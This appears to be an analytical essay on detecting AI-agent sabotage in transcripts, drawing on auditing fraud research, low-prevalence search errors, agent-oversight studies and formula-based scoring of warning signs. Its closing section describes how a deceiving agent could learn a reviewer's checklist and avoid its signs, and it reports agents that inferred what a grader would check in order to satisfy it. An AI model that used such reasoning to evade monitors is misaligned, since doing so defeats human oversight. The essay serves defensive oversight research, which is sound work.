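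A disclosure checklist lists things that should be present, not red flags. A comparable checklist for transcripts might cover whether the agent ran the tests, summarised its changes and stayed in its assigned folder. An agent could do all of this and still have weakened the tests. If reviewers answer to the team that wants to release the model, that team may also influence them as a client influences an auditor. In an article for the Rotterdam School of Management (2017), van Rinsum suggests prompting auditors to expect mistakes and to consider managers' motives for opportunistic reporting. The experiment did not test that remedy.

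### Why rare targets are easy to miss

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping objects, a simplified version of screening luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

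People who rarely find a target tend to answer "nothing there" sooner. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly made people require more evidence before reporting a target. They missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms, so their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) changed little. Requiring more evidence makes sense when targets are rare and the goal is to make as few mistakes as possible, but not when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does in cancer screening and probably in the search for sabotage.

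Volunteers answering too quickly out of habit may have caused some of the original effect. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that most of it disappeared in a simple search task when people could correct their previous answer. In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that allowing corrections did not remove the effect in harder searches resembling luggage screening. Transcript reviewers have plenty of time to correct a slip, so only the part of the effect that remains when people can correct their answers is likely to matter for them.

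Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where cancer was rare. Radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. Radiologists who read the same images in a session where half showed cancer missed 12%, though they may also have behaved differently because they knew the session was a study.

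An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy when prevalence varied between 2% and 28%. The two results can both be right, because Gur and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, which would not change if only the threshold shifted.

Transcript reviewers probably encounter confirmed sabotage even less often than these radiologists encountered cancer. Suppose five reviewers share 50 transcripts a week and one in 1,000 contains sabotage. Each would read 520 transcripts a year and see a real case about once every two years. They would also repeatedly find that whatever made the monitor flag a transcript was harmless.

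A checklist could strengthen that lesson, because any one sign of sabotage may be even rarer than sabotage itself. A reviewer who has marked "agent disabled logging" as absent 500 times may start to fill in the answer before checking. No study appears to have tested this on transcript reviewers. Mixing planted cases into the work might help, because it raises the base rate and shows how many of them reviewers catch.

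### People overseeing AI agents

The most direct evidence on attention comes from people who use AI agents for coding or browsing. Their lapses are only a rough guide to how transcript reviewers lapse, because these users supervise the agent while trying to get something done, whereas a reviewer's whole job is to judge the record.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test. The announcement explains why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, would have an automated classifier check its actions instead of asking users to approve each one. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

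Testers rejected dangerous commands 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed six that a tester caught, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was justifying a change to its product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Each saw just one dangerous command, however long the session lasted, and the study did not vary how rare the danger was, so the decline could reflect tiredness, habit or impatience. Even so, a rejection rate of 5% for a clearly dangerous command means most testers were approving requests without taking in their content.

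In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks with a coding agent to study how they checked its work. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automated checks that participants had to run. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%).

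The researchers traced how far people got with each defect.

| Stage reached | Number of the 71 defects |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects by other routes. They stopped at the automated check only six times, so few of them treated passing it as enough reason to stop. The biggest loss came at the next stage, where many people checked further but chose a test that could not have revealed the defect. Some reran the example supplied with the task, and others asked the agent to review its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. A person could have discovered this by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero.

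Participants would have truthfully answered yes to a checklist item asking "Did you verify the agent's work?" in almost all of these cases. They also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect.

Noticing a failure seems to have briefly restored participants' attention. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the pattern suggestive. If the pattern holds, a reviewer who has just caught a dishonest agent may soon expect honesty again.

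An agent's choices can narrow a supervisor's attention much as a checklist might. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden fees. People supervising an agent on these sites noticed somewhat fewer of the manipulations than people browsing alone. Several supervisors said they had looked only at the product or tab the agent had selected.

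Yet in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. They often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, and so avoided tricks they had not identified. A transcript reviewer could similarly escalate any behaviour they can't explain, without first matching it to a known kind of sabotage, though this would produce more false alarms.

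### Sensible trust and lost attention

Approving an agent's work without close study is not always a mistake. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. We can't tell from that figure alone how attentive they are, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were acceptable.

Reading every request carefully may not be worth the time. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to check properly, a user spends about 56 hours to catch one. Skipping the check is reasonable when the likely damage is the loss of a scratch file that the agent can restore, but much harder to defend when the agent could delete a customer database.

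Users seem to be more selective when a decision matters more to them. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that the same people can still exercise judgment, though plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, or depend more on taste.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched their agents work, and mostly skimmed when they did. The researchers think this was partly because the developers had split the work into small tasks whose results they could review afterward, which is a reasonable way to save effort. But skimming also let subtle errors through when tasks were long and complex.

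Dissanayake and colleagues heard a similar mixture from 12 regular AI users. Some had decided that a low-stakes task did not need close checking. Others realised only later that they had stopped evaluating the output, for example after finding that an AI system had cited a nonexistent article.

Reviewers should look more closely when the stakes are higher or there is more reason for suspicion. Anthropic's testers did not, since they approved commands that a careful reader would have recognised as dangerous. It is less clear whether the participants who missed hidden defects also fell short. They had been told the limits of the automated checks, but at least one considered the tasks low stakes and chose to put in less effort.

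Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on research into automation and does not measure this decline in people who review transcripts. They suggest useful things to monitor, such as whether review time rises with the complexity of the agent's work and whether people ask for more information when more is at stake. These measures need careful interpretation. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time was presumably spent on the repair.

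Trust is less reasonable for transcript reviewers, because a monitor has already flagged the transcript as suspicious and there may be no later stage to catch what they miss. They can still reasonably skim long stretches of routine output. A low escalation rate doesn't show whether they are careful or careless, so a company needs their hit rate to judge that.

### When a list keeps people looking

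A checklist can also keep a reviewer from stopping too early. Without one, a reviewer may settle on an explanation after ten minutes and never open the part of the record that contradicts it. A list that names each part of the record gives the reviewer a reason to check each one. Pincus's questionnaire may have made auditors' search more complete in this way, even though it hurt their judgment of what they found.

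The evidence for lists is better in tasks where each item has a fairly clear answer. In a 2006 study by Bierstaker and Thibodeau, cited by Van Rinsum and colleagues, auditors with a questionnaire about a company's internal controls identified more weaknesses than auditors without one. A missing control is easier to confirm than a dishonest motive, so the result supports a list of things to inspect more than a list of warning signs to add up.

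Reviewers can look everywhere and still miss a problem. Radiology textbooks recommend inspecting an image in a fixed order so that nothing gets left out. In *Systematic Viewing in Radiology*, Kok and colleagues (2016) trained 75 students to read chest X-rays in a fixed order, to cover the whole image in any order, or to view it unsystematically. Students trained to use a fixed order did no better than those who viewed images unsystematically, and students trained to cover the whole image did worse than both. The students were beginners and may not have known enough to recognise what they saw. Reviewers new to sabotage could have the same difficulty.

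When a reviewer uses a list may matter as much as what it contains. The three auditors who used White and Harding's checklist searched on their own first and then looked for gaps, so the list could extend their search but not replace it. But there is little sign that it helped. White and Harding found no additional risks that the one manager among the three auditors identified by using it.

Accounting researcher Ashley Austin studies how auditors forget about fraud during an audit. *Remembering Fraud in the Future* (2023) treats this as a problem of prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later while busy with something else. Auditors discuss fraud when they plan an audit, but most of the work that follows is routine testing, such as matching invoices to payments. They may know the signs of fraud and still not think of them when one turns up among the invoices.

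A form that auditors complete during planning would do little about this, and one they complete after testing may come too late to change what they noticed. Transcript reviewers could have the same problem. After an hour of working out whether each command succeeded, a reviewer may be judging the agent's competence and no longer its honesty. A short question at intervals about whether the latest actions served the user's task could remind the reviewer to consider honesty without adding another form to finish.

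## Adding up the signs by formula or by judgment

A reviewer with a checklist has to find the signs and then combine the ticks and blanks into a verdict. Pincus's questionnaire seems to have improved auditors' search for signs but not their judgment of the fraudulent company. If reviewers struggle mainly to weigh the signs, a company could still have them fill in the checklist but use a fixed formula to compute the score, which psychologists call mechanical combination.

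How the answers are combined is central to the main defence of checklists. Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, point out that some of the criticism concerns generic lists that individual auditors filled in, combining the answers by their own judgment. That description fits Wood's experiment, in which auditors had to turn 19 yes-or-no answers into one rating in their heads. Boritz and Timoshenko expect better results from lists that fit the client and the task, if auditors also use a formal model to combine the answers.

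Their article is a commentary on earlier research and does not test such a list. It recommends both tailoring the list, which changes the signs auditors look for, and using a formula, which changes how they add up the signs they find. Most of the evidence concerns the formula, and much of it comes from fields other than auditing.

### How formulas compare with experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well professionals and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would get good grades. The rules did at least as well as the professionals in almost all of the studies.

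An expert makes a prediction by thinking the case over, perhaps with colleagues. A formula can use the same facts, including ratings a person has made, but it applies the same calculation every time. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* compared the two methods across 136 studies and found that formulas almost always matched or beat human judgment.

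*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies on health and behaviour, found formulas modestly more accurate than experts, by about 10% on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties, in which case the formula is still preferable if it costs less to use. But a scheming agent might have a reason to defeat a formula, which the patients and students in such studies seldom do.

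Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a formula doesn't need precise weights. In one of his examples, students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect. A formula that gave the ten facts equal weight reached 0.60.

Dawes also reported results for formulas built to imitate each student's own predictions. These reached 0.50 on average, although they used only the student's own way of weighing the facts. The likely reason is that a formula weighs a fact the same way every time, while a person's weighting varies from case to case, perhaps because they are tired or still thinking about the previous case.

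In these examples, people still had to choose the facts and know whether each one pointed to good or bad grades. People would have to do the same with the signs in a formula for transcripts. If they counted a sign that is more common in honest work as a red flag, the formula would repeat that mistake every time the sign appeared.

### Formulas for detecting fraud

The experiment in *Reliance on Decision Aids* fits Boritz and Timoshenko's argument. Auditors did better with a statistical model than with a checklist or no aid. The model gave them only a suggested assessment, whereas checklist users had to combine the signs themselves.

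Users of the expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists, did best and chose the next steps in the audit more consistently. The researchers had designed it to involve the auditor because people often ignore decision aids that would improve their decisions. A reviewer may likewise trust a score more if they can see how each of their answers changed it. Auditors made the final assessment in every group, so the experiment measured how well people used a formula's advice, not how well the formula would have done alone.

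Bell and Carcello (2000), in *A decision aid for assessing the likelihood of fraudulent financial reporting*, compared a formula directly with auditors. They used 77 audits of fraudulent companies and 305 audits with no fraud to build a logistic regression, a standard statistical model of the form

log odds of fraud = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x records a risk factor, for instance as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The computer calculates the weights (the b's) that best fit the known outcomes. The final model covered weak internal controls, rapid growth, poor or inconsistent profitability, undue emphasis on meeting earnings forecasts, managers who lied to the auditors or were very evasive, and whether the company was publicly owned. It also had a separate weight for the combination of weak controls and an aggressive attitude to financial reporting.

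The model assessed the fraudulent companies significantly more accurately than practising auditors did, and the two did not differ significantly on the honest companies. The model's advantage is unlikely to have come from rating every company as riskier, because that would probably have made it less accurate on the honest ones.

The model's advantage is likely to be smaller in practice. The 77 frauds in the comparison came from the sample Bell and Carcello used to develop the model, and models usually do worse on new cases. Lying or evasive managers may also be easier to recognise after a fraud has come to light. If the people recording this factor already knew the outcome, the model would give it too much weight.

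The model's probabilities need correcting too, because 20% of the companies in the sample were fraudulent. If the true base rate is 1%, the odds from the model have to be multiplied by the real odds divided by the sample's odds:

(1 ÷ 99) ÷ (77 ÷ 305) ≈ 0.04

After the correction for the base rate, a company that the model rates at 50% has about a 4% probability of fraud, and the order of the companies stays the same. A transcript formula built from equal numbers of sabotaged and honest transcripts would need a larger correction. At a base rate of 1%, an output of 50% would mean a 1% probability of sabotage.

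### Counting ticks and weighting them

The simplest formula adds up the ticks. It is easy to explain and easy to apply, but it treats every sign as equally informative.

A better formula gives each sign a weight based on its likelihood ratio. Multiplying ratios is awkward to do by hand, so statisticians take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

points = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

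On this scale, 10 points multiply the odds by ten, 3 points roughly double them, and 0 points don't change them. A sign has one point value when it is present and another when it is absent.

This example uses only three signs from the earlier ten-item checklist. The strong sign appears in 40% of sabotaged transcripts and 4% of honest ones, and two of the weak ones each appear in 10% of sabotaged transcripts and 8% of honest ones. The percentages are still invented.

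| Sign | Ratio if present | Points if present | Ratio if absent | Points if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | +10 | 0.625 | −2 |
| Each weak sign | 1.25 | +1 | 0.98 | −0.1 |

If the signs occur independently, the points add up as follows for a base rate of 1%.

| Signs present | Ticks | Total points | Change in the odds | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2.2 | × 0.60 | 0.6% |
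| One weak sign | 1 | −1.2 | × 0.76 | 0.8% |
| Both weak signs | 2 | −0.1 | × 0.98 | 1.0% |
| Strong sign only | 1 | 9.8 | × 9.6 | 8.8% |
| Strong sign and one weak sign | 2 | 10.9 | × 12.2 | 11.0% |
| All three | 3 | 11.9 | × 15.6 | 13.6% |

Counting the signs ranks a transcript with both weak signs above one with only the strong sign. But having both weak signs without the strong one barely changes the odds, while having only the strong sign raises them nearly tenfold.

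The cost becomes clear when a company has to decide which transcripts to escalate. Of 10,000 transcripts, 100 would contain sabotage.

| Rule for escalating | Sabotaged transcripts escalated | Honest transcripts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| At least one tick | 51 of 100 | 1,856 of 9,900 |
| At least two ticks | 8 of 100 | 122 of 9,900 |
| At least 9 points | 40 of 100 | 396 of 9,900 |
| Strong sign present | 40 of 100 | 396 of 9,900 |

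No threshold for the number of ticks works as well as the points. Requiring one tick catches 11 more cases of sabotage than requiring 9 points, but adds 1,460 false alarms. Requiring two ticks misses most of the sabotage.

Dawes's equal weights worked well under different conditions. Each of his facts was useful for predicting grades, and many were measurements with a range of values, so a high score on one could make up for a low score on another, whereas a tick is either present or absent. Putting the signs on a common scale before adding them, as Dawes did with his measurements, would not fix the count here. The strong sign would get 4.9 units and each weak one 3.7, so two weak signs would still outweigh the strong one.

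Counting signs is reasonable when the signs on a list are about equally informative. A company that removed the weak signs could therefore let reviewers count the rest without losing much accuracy.

### Relying on the single best sign

In the last table, a reviewer who looks only for the strong sign makes the same decisions as one who adds up the points. When one sign is far more informative than the others, the weaker ones rarely change what a reviewer should do.

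Experiments on lying suggest that people can benefit from this kind of simplicity. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran nine studies in which people judged true and false accounts. In some studies, students described what they had just done on campus. The liars had staged the theft of an exam and pretended that their visit had been ordinary.

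Some participants judged honesty however they liked. Others rated only how detailed each account was, because earlier research had found that truthful accounts tend to contain more detail. The researchers averaged the ratings for each account and used a cut-off taken from a separate group of participants to classify it as truthful or deceptive. Free judgments were correct 50% to 52% of the time, and classifications based on detail were correct 65% to 67% of the time.

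In another of the studies, four interviewers scored detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored at least 6. They correctly classified 91% of truth tellers and 67% of liars. A verdict of "lying" therefore had a likelihood ratio of nearly 8, but this comes from only 44 interviews, with no comparison group.

Verschuere and colleagues also tested whether additional cues help. Some participants considered only detail, while others also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. People with the single cue did better. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 participants.

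| Experiment | Detail only, with no fixed rule | Detail only, with a fixed cut-off | Four cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, study 8 | 58.9% | – | 54.3% |
| Verschuere and colleagues, study 9 | – | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk | 62.4% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

In the repeat study, people who considered only detail did better than those with four cues only if they also had a fixed cut-off, and the evidence for that advantage was weak. Without the cut-off, they did slightly worse. The original advantage may therefore be due as much to the cut-off as to the smaller number of cues. No group had a formula for combining the four cues, which is the approach Boritz and Timoshenko's argument supports.

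Verschuere and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants rated statements on 11 cues before deciding whether each was true. The participants correctly rated the truthful statements as more detailed, but they lost the benefit of that evidence when they combined it with everything else, and their final verdicts were no better than chance.

A single-cue rule depends on having the right cue. When Verschuere and colleagues asked people to rate how much a speaker looked away, the ratings of liars and truth-tellers differed by an average of only 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 1.73 for detail. But detail can also mislead observers. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, 43% of observers without instructions about cues recognised that an interviewee was lying, compared with only 23% of those told to look for detail. A single liar who tells a detailed story could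 produce that result, but a reviewer may also meet such a liar.

A fixed rule also doesn't prevent errors in the ratings. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, showed participants truth-tellers who looked away and liars who held the viewer's gaze. People using the detail rule still did better than people judging freely, but the misleading behaviour affected them somewhat. Similarly, a confident, polite agent could bias a reviewer's ratings of a transcript, even if a formula then combined those ratings perfectly.

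*How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* accepts that the total number of details is the most informative verbal cue but argues that it is unsuitable for lie detection, partly because investigators seldom have time to transcribe an interview and count the details. That objection matters less for agents, whose records are already text. A more serious objection is that a language model can easily produce convincing detail, so the cue probably doesn't carry over to agents.

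Verschuere and colleagues expect human liars to add detail when the stakes are high. An agent that knew which sign reviewers relied on could similarly avoid showing it. A single-sign rule would be safer if it used a sign that the agent cannot easily control, such as a mismatch between its summary and the tool outputs.

Relying on one sign also ignores evidence when several others are moderately strong. Suppose a list adds three independent signs to the strong one, each appearing in 30% of sabotaged transcripts and 10% of honest ones. If a transcript has all three but not the strong sign, its odds of sabotage are 17 times the base-rate odds. If it has only the strong sign, they are less than 5 times the base-rate odds. A reviewer who looked only for the strong sign would escalate the less suspicious transcript.

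### When signs overlap

Adding points is valid only if the signs are independent within each group of transcripts. Among sabotaged transcripts, finding one sign must not make another more or less likely, and the same must hold among honest transcripts. For signs A and B, this means

share of sabotaged transcripts with both = share with A × share with B

and likewise for honest ones.

Signs of sabotage will often not be independent, because one action can produce several of them. Suppose one item on a checklist is "the summary leaves out a failed test" and another is "the agent tells the user that all tests passed". Each appears in 40% of sabotaged transcripts and 4% of honest ones. If they were independent within each group, both would appear in 16% of sabotaged transcripts and 0.16% of honest ones, making the pair 100 times as common in sabotaged transcripts.

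But an agent that leaves out a failed test will often say that everything passed. If both signs appear together in 30% of sabotaged transcripts and 2% of honest ones, the ratio is only 15. At a base rate of 1%, the points would give a 50% probability of sabotage, when the correct figure is about 13%.

Two signs can also mean more together than their separate ratios suggest. Suppose 80% of saboteurs and 80% of honest agents read a rule that forbids opening a certain folder, so reading it has a ratio of 1. Suppose also that 20% of saboteurs and 4% of honest agents open the folder, which is a ratio of 5. Most of the honest agents that open it never read the rule. If 18% of saboteurs and 0.5% of honest agents both read the rule and open the folder, the combination has a ratio of 36, while adding the points for each sign separately would give a ratio of only 5.

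Bell and Carcello's formula handles this kind of case by giving extra weight to weak controls combined with an aggressive attitude. A transcript formula could likewise add weight when an agent breaks a limit after reading it, since the combination is better evidence of motive than the violation alone. When signs overlap, the simplest remedy is to merge them into one item or count only the strongest sign from each event. Counting ticks does not avoid the problem, because one false statement that fits three items would still get three ticks.

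### Formulas without known outcomes

The main practical objection to a formula is that building one requires knowing which past cases were deceptive. Auditing has enough exposed frauds for this, but confirmed sabotage by AI agents is far scarcer. In *Effects Of A Decision Aid For The Assessment Of Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Tseng and Chang built another logistic model from 45 fraudulent and 206 honest audits, using the risk factors in SAS 82.

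A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each weight. Bell and Carcello had 11 frauds for each of their seven weights. If a company's reviewers read 50 transcripts a week and one in 1,000 contained sabotage, they would need about 27 years to see the 70 cases required for seven weights, even if they recognised every one.

Estimates from small samples are very imprecise. If a sign appears in 4 of 10 known cases of sabotage, a 95% confidence interval for its true frequency runs from about 12% to 74%. If the sign also appears in 4% of honest transcripts, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 18. A company can estimate a sign's frequency in honest transcripts much more accurately because it has many such transcripts.

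Synthetic sabotage can provide more cases, but a formula fitted closely to it may reflect quirks of the simulation. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested AI monitors and found that elaborately tuned instructions generally did no better in new settings than the best of a few simple ones.

A company can also build a formula without data on outcomes. Dawes's imitations of judges needed only the judges' own predictions, so a company could fit a formula to its reviewers' past verdicts and apply their reasoning more consistently. But this works only if the reviewers have some skill to imitate. The auditors who looked for sabotage in AI safety research did little better than chance, so a formula that imitated them would still do poorly, even if it was more consistent.

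Another approach is to write the rule directly from a definition of scheming. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) does this with five criteria tied to cited evidence. Its AI monitor agreed with 83% of human labels, but the reported figures imply that it labelled every transcript as scheming.

Experts could also guess the weights. Rough guesses are good enough for ranking when the signs differ greatly in strength. In the example with one strong sign and two weak ones, a transcript with only the strong sign should still rank above one with both weak signs even if the strong sign's true ratio were as low as 1.6 instead of 10. But the estimated probability of 8.8% for that transcript would be far too high, since the true figure would be about 1.5%.

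A company with few confirmed cases could therefore use guessed points to decide which transcripts its experts read first, if it has good reason to believe that each sign is more common in transcripts with sabotage than in those without. It should not present the score to reviewers as a probability of sabotage, or clear a transcript just because its score is low.

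## Where judgment of the whole case does better

A formula weighs signs more consistently than a person does, but it can use only the signs on its list. A reviewer who reads the whole case can also use evidence that nobody anticipated and consider how all the evidence fits together.

### What an account of the case adds

White and Harding's auditors mostly worked from a mental picture of the client and looked for anything that didn't fit it. This can turn up a warning sign that no list contains, because the auditor only needs to know what an ordinary business looks like. A reviewer who understands an agent's task could likewise notice a step that doesn't belong.

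Reading the whole case can also reveal that ordinary steps add up to something harmful. Simon (2008), in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, describes a company that sharply raises several customers' credit limits but doesn't increase the sum it sets aside for unpaid bills. Either fact alone could have an ordinary cause, but if the managers also want to continue a run of rising profits, the two together suggest that they are selling to customers who may never pay and hiding the expected losses.

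A reviewer can also weigh an innocent explanation, which a list of warning signs usually omits. Bayes' rule applies to a whole pattern of evidence just as it does to a single sign. Suppose a pattern of file changes appears in 30% of sabotaged transcripts and 1% of honest ones. If 1% of all transcripts are sabotaged, finding the pattern raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 23%. The reviewer then learns that the user had asked for the changes. If such a request accompanies the pattern in 10% of sabotaged cases and 80% of honest ones, the probability falls to about 4%. These percentages are invented, and the method's weak point is that a reviewer would have to estimate them in practice.

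If a reviewer has to write down an account of the case, another person can check the reviewer's holistic judgment against the transcript. The account should state what the agent was trying to do, what it knew about its limits, which steps served its aim and how an innocent agent might have come to take the same steps. The reviewer can also use the account to predict what other evidence should exist. For example, if the agent hid a failed test, the test output should contain the failure.

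A detailed account can be more convincing than it should be. If it has five independent parts and each is 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 33%. The reviewer should therefore rate the central claim, such as "the agent knowingly misled the user", separately from the story around it.

### Asking what a deceiver would want

Strategic reasoning means working out what a deceiver would want, do and hide, and using that to decide where to look. The University of Alabama describes three levels of it in auditing. At the lowest level, auditors follow standard procedures. At the next, they adjust the audit to account for how managers might manipulate the accounts. At the highest, they also anticipate how managers would respond to the audit.

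In *How Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Can Help Auditors Detect Fraud* (2012), Hoffman and Zimbelman summarise an experiment they published in 2009. Audit managers planned an audit for a company with a high risk of fraud. Some first considered how the client might be concealing a fraud, and some discussed the case in groups. The researchers' benchmark for the plans was a set of changes to the standard procedures that a panel of fraud experts had identified as effective for this case.

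Managers made better plans when they reasoned strategically or discussed the problem in a group, but doing both was no better than doing either alone. A company with few reviewers could therefore start by having one person ask how an agent might be hiding something, since this takes fewer people than a group discussion.

Simon tested a more structured version on 85 auditors, most of them from the four largest firms. All of them read a case based on a real fraud, with a list of which red flags were present and which were absent, and a set of financial ratios. About half then marked the ratios that differed from what they expected, named up to three goals that could lead the managers to commit fraud, and listed the red flags and ratios that fitted each goal. Everyone then listed specific ways the managers might be committing fraud. Simon and a second coder counted a suggestion as relevant if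 it related to the fraud that had taken place.

| | With the questions about goals | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant suggestions | 2.26 | 1.61 |
| Share of suggestions that were relevant | 52% | 40% |
| All suggestions | 4.05 | 3.91 |
| Minutes spent on the case | 46 | 36 |

The differences in the number of relevant suggestions and in their share of the total were statistically significant (p = .01 and .04). The total number of suggestions hardly changed, so the questions seem to have made the auditors' suggestions more relevant without leading them to suspect more kinds of fraud.

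The extra ten minutes may explain some of the improvement. The company was fraudulent in every version of the case, so the experiment can't show whether the same questions would lead auditors to suspect fraud at honest companies. And because every participant had the red flags, the result supports reasoning about goals in addition to using a list, but doesn't show that auditors would do as well without one.

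Simon also had half of the auditors write down how they expected the ratios to change before seeing the company's results, but this didn't help. Among those who answered the questions about goals, the auditors who had written down their expectations made slightly fewer relevant suggestions than those who hadn't (2.00 against 2.63).

### From a better theory to a better search

A good theory of the deception is useful only if it changes where people look. Asare and Wright found that higher fraud ratings often don't lead to better procedures. In 2017, Mock, Srivastava and Wright also reported, from an experiment with 76 experienced auditors, that a formal risk model helped auditors tell high from low fraud risk but did not lead them to plan more effective procedures for detecting fraud.

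Simon found that auditors who made more relevant suggestions also planned more procedures that would have targeted the fraud. Their overall fraud rating did not predict how many of these procedures they planned. Auditors who made more irrelevant suggestions planned more procedures that would have missed the fraud. Knowing how a fraud might work therefore seems more useful than being generally suspicious.

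This link comes from a regression rather than random assignment, though, so abler auditors may have done better at both tasks. The form also asked for up to three procedures for each suggestion, so auditors with more relevant suggestions had more places to write relevant procedures. Hoffman and Zimbelman's result is stronger evidence because they compared the plans directly. But according to Simon, a 2007 version of their study used the same fraud as his own study and Asare and Wright's. Strategic reasoning might work less well on other frauds.

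Judging deliberate deception separately from error may help too. In a 2018 experiment by Popova, some auditors rated the risks of error and fraud separately, while others used the traditional categories. The first group responded better to high fraud risk, adding more procedures outside the standard programme and assigning more experienced staff. Knapp and Knapp reported in 2001 that auditors analysed a company's figures more effectively when explicitly told to assess fraud risk, and that managers did better than less experienced seniors.

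Discussion can improve the theories a team considers. In *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* (2007), teams produced fewer ideas than their members had produced separately, but more good ones. Their ratings of fraud risk also rose, especially when fraud was present, which suggests that discussion did more than make them generally suspicious. *Auditors’ Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud* (2010) surveyed auditors about 179 audits and found that real sessions vary widely. It also found some evidence that good sessions strengthened the connection between risk factors and ratings of fraud risk.

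The Journal of Accountancy advises that only the person leading such a session should hold a checklist. Its reasoning is that people take an idea more seriously when they think it is their own than when they think it came from a list. This is practical advice, not an experimental result, but reviewers discussing a transcript could easily try it.

### A deceiver who knows the list

One argument for holistic judgment is that a fixed list stops working once a deceiver knows it. The argument has three premises:

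1. A deceiver can learn which signs are on the list.
2. A deceiver who knows the signs can avoid showing them.
3. Honest people or agents have no reason to avoid the signs, so the deceiver ends up looking cleaner than they do.

A manager can easily learn the signs of accounting fraud because the auditing standards that list them are public. Agents may also try to find out how someone will check their work, and a deceiver can plan around a list without knowing what is on it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had used public information about their test to infer what its automated grader would check, and they put great effort into satisfying it, but the grader did not make the check they feared.

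There is some evidence that deceivers adapt to what they learn. Auditors spend less time on accounts they consider low-risk, and *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* notes that managers can exploit this by misstating those accounts. Culverhouse College of Business' *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* reports a study in which managers learned that auditors were reasoning strategically, which included thinking about the managers' motives. The managers became less likely to commit fraud, but the fraud became harder to detect. This suggests that deceivers can adapt to holistic judgment as well as to a list.

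Looking cleaner than an honest actor is harder. Suppose a sign originally has a likelihood ratio of 10. For the sign to become useless, sabotaging agents would have to avoid it in 90% of the cases where they would otherwise have shown it. Only beyond that point would a tick suggest innocence. In general,

share of appearances a deceiver must avoid = 1 − (1 ÷ likelihood ratio)

A weak sign with a ratio of 1.25 stops being informative if a misbehaving agent avoids a fifth of its appearances. A long list of weak signs is therefore much easier to defeat than a short list of strong ones, even if every item is public.

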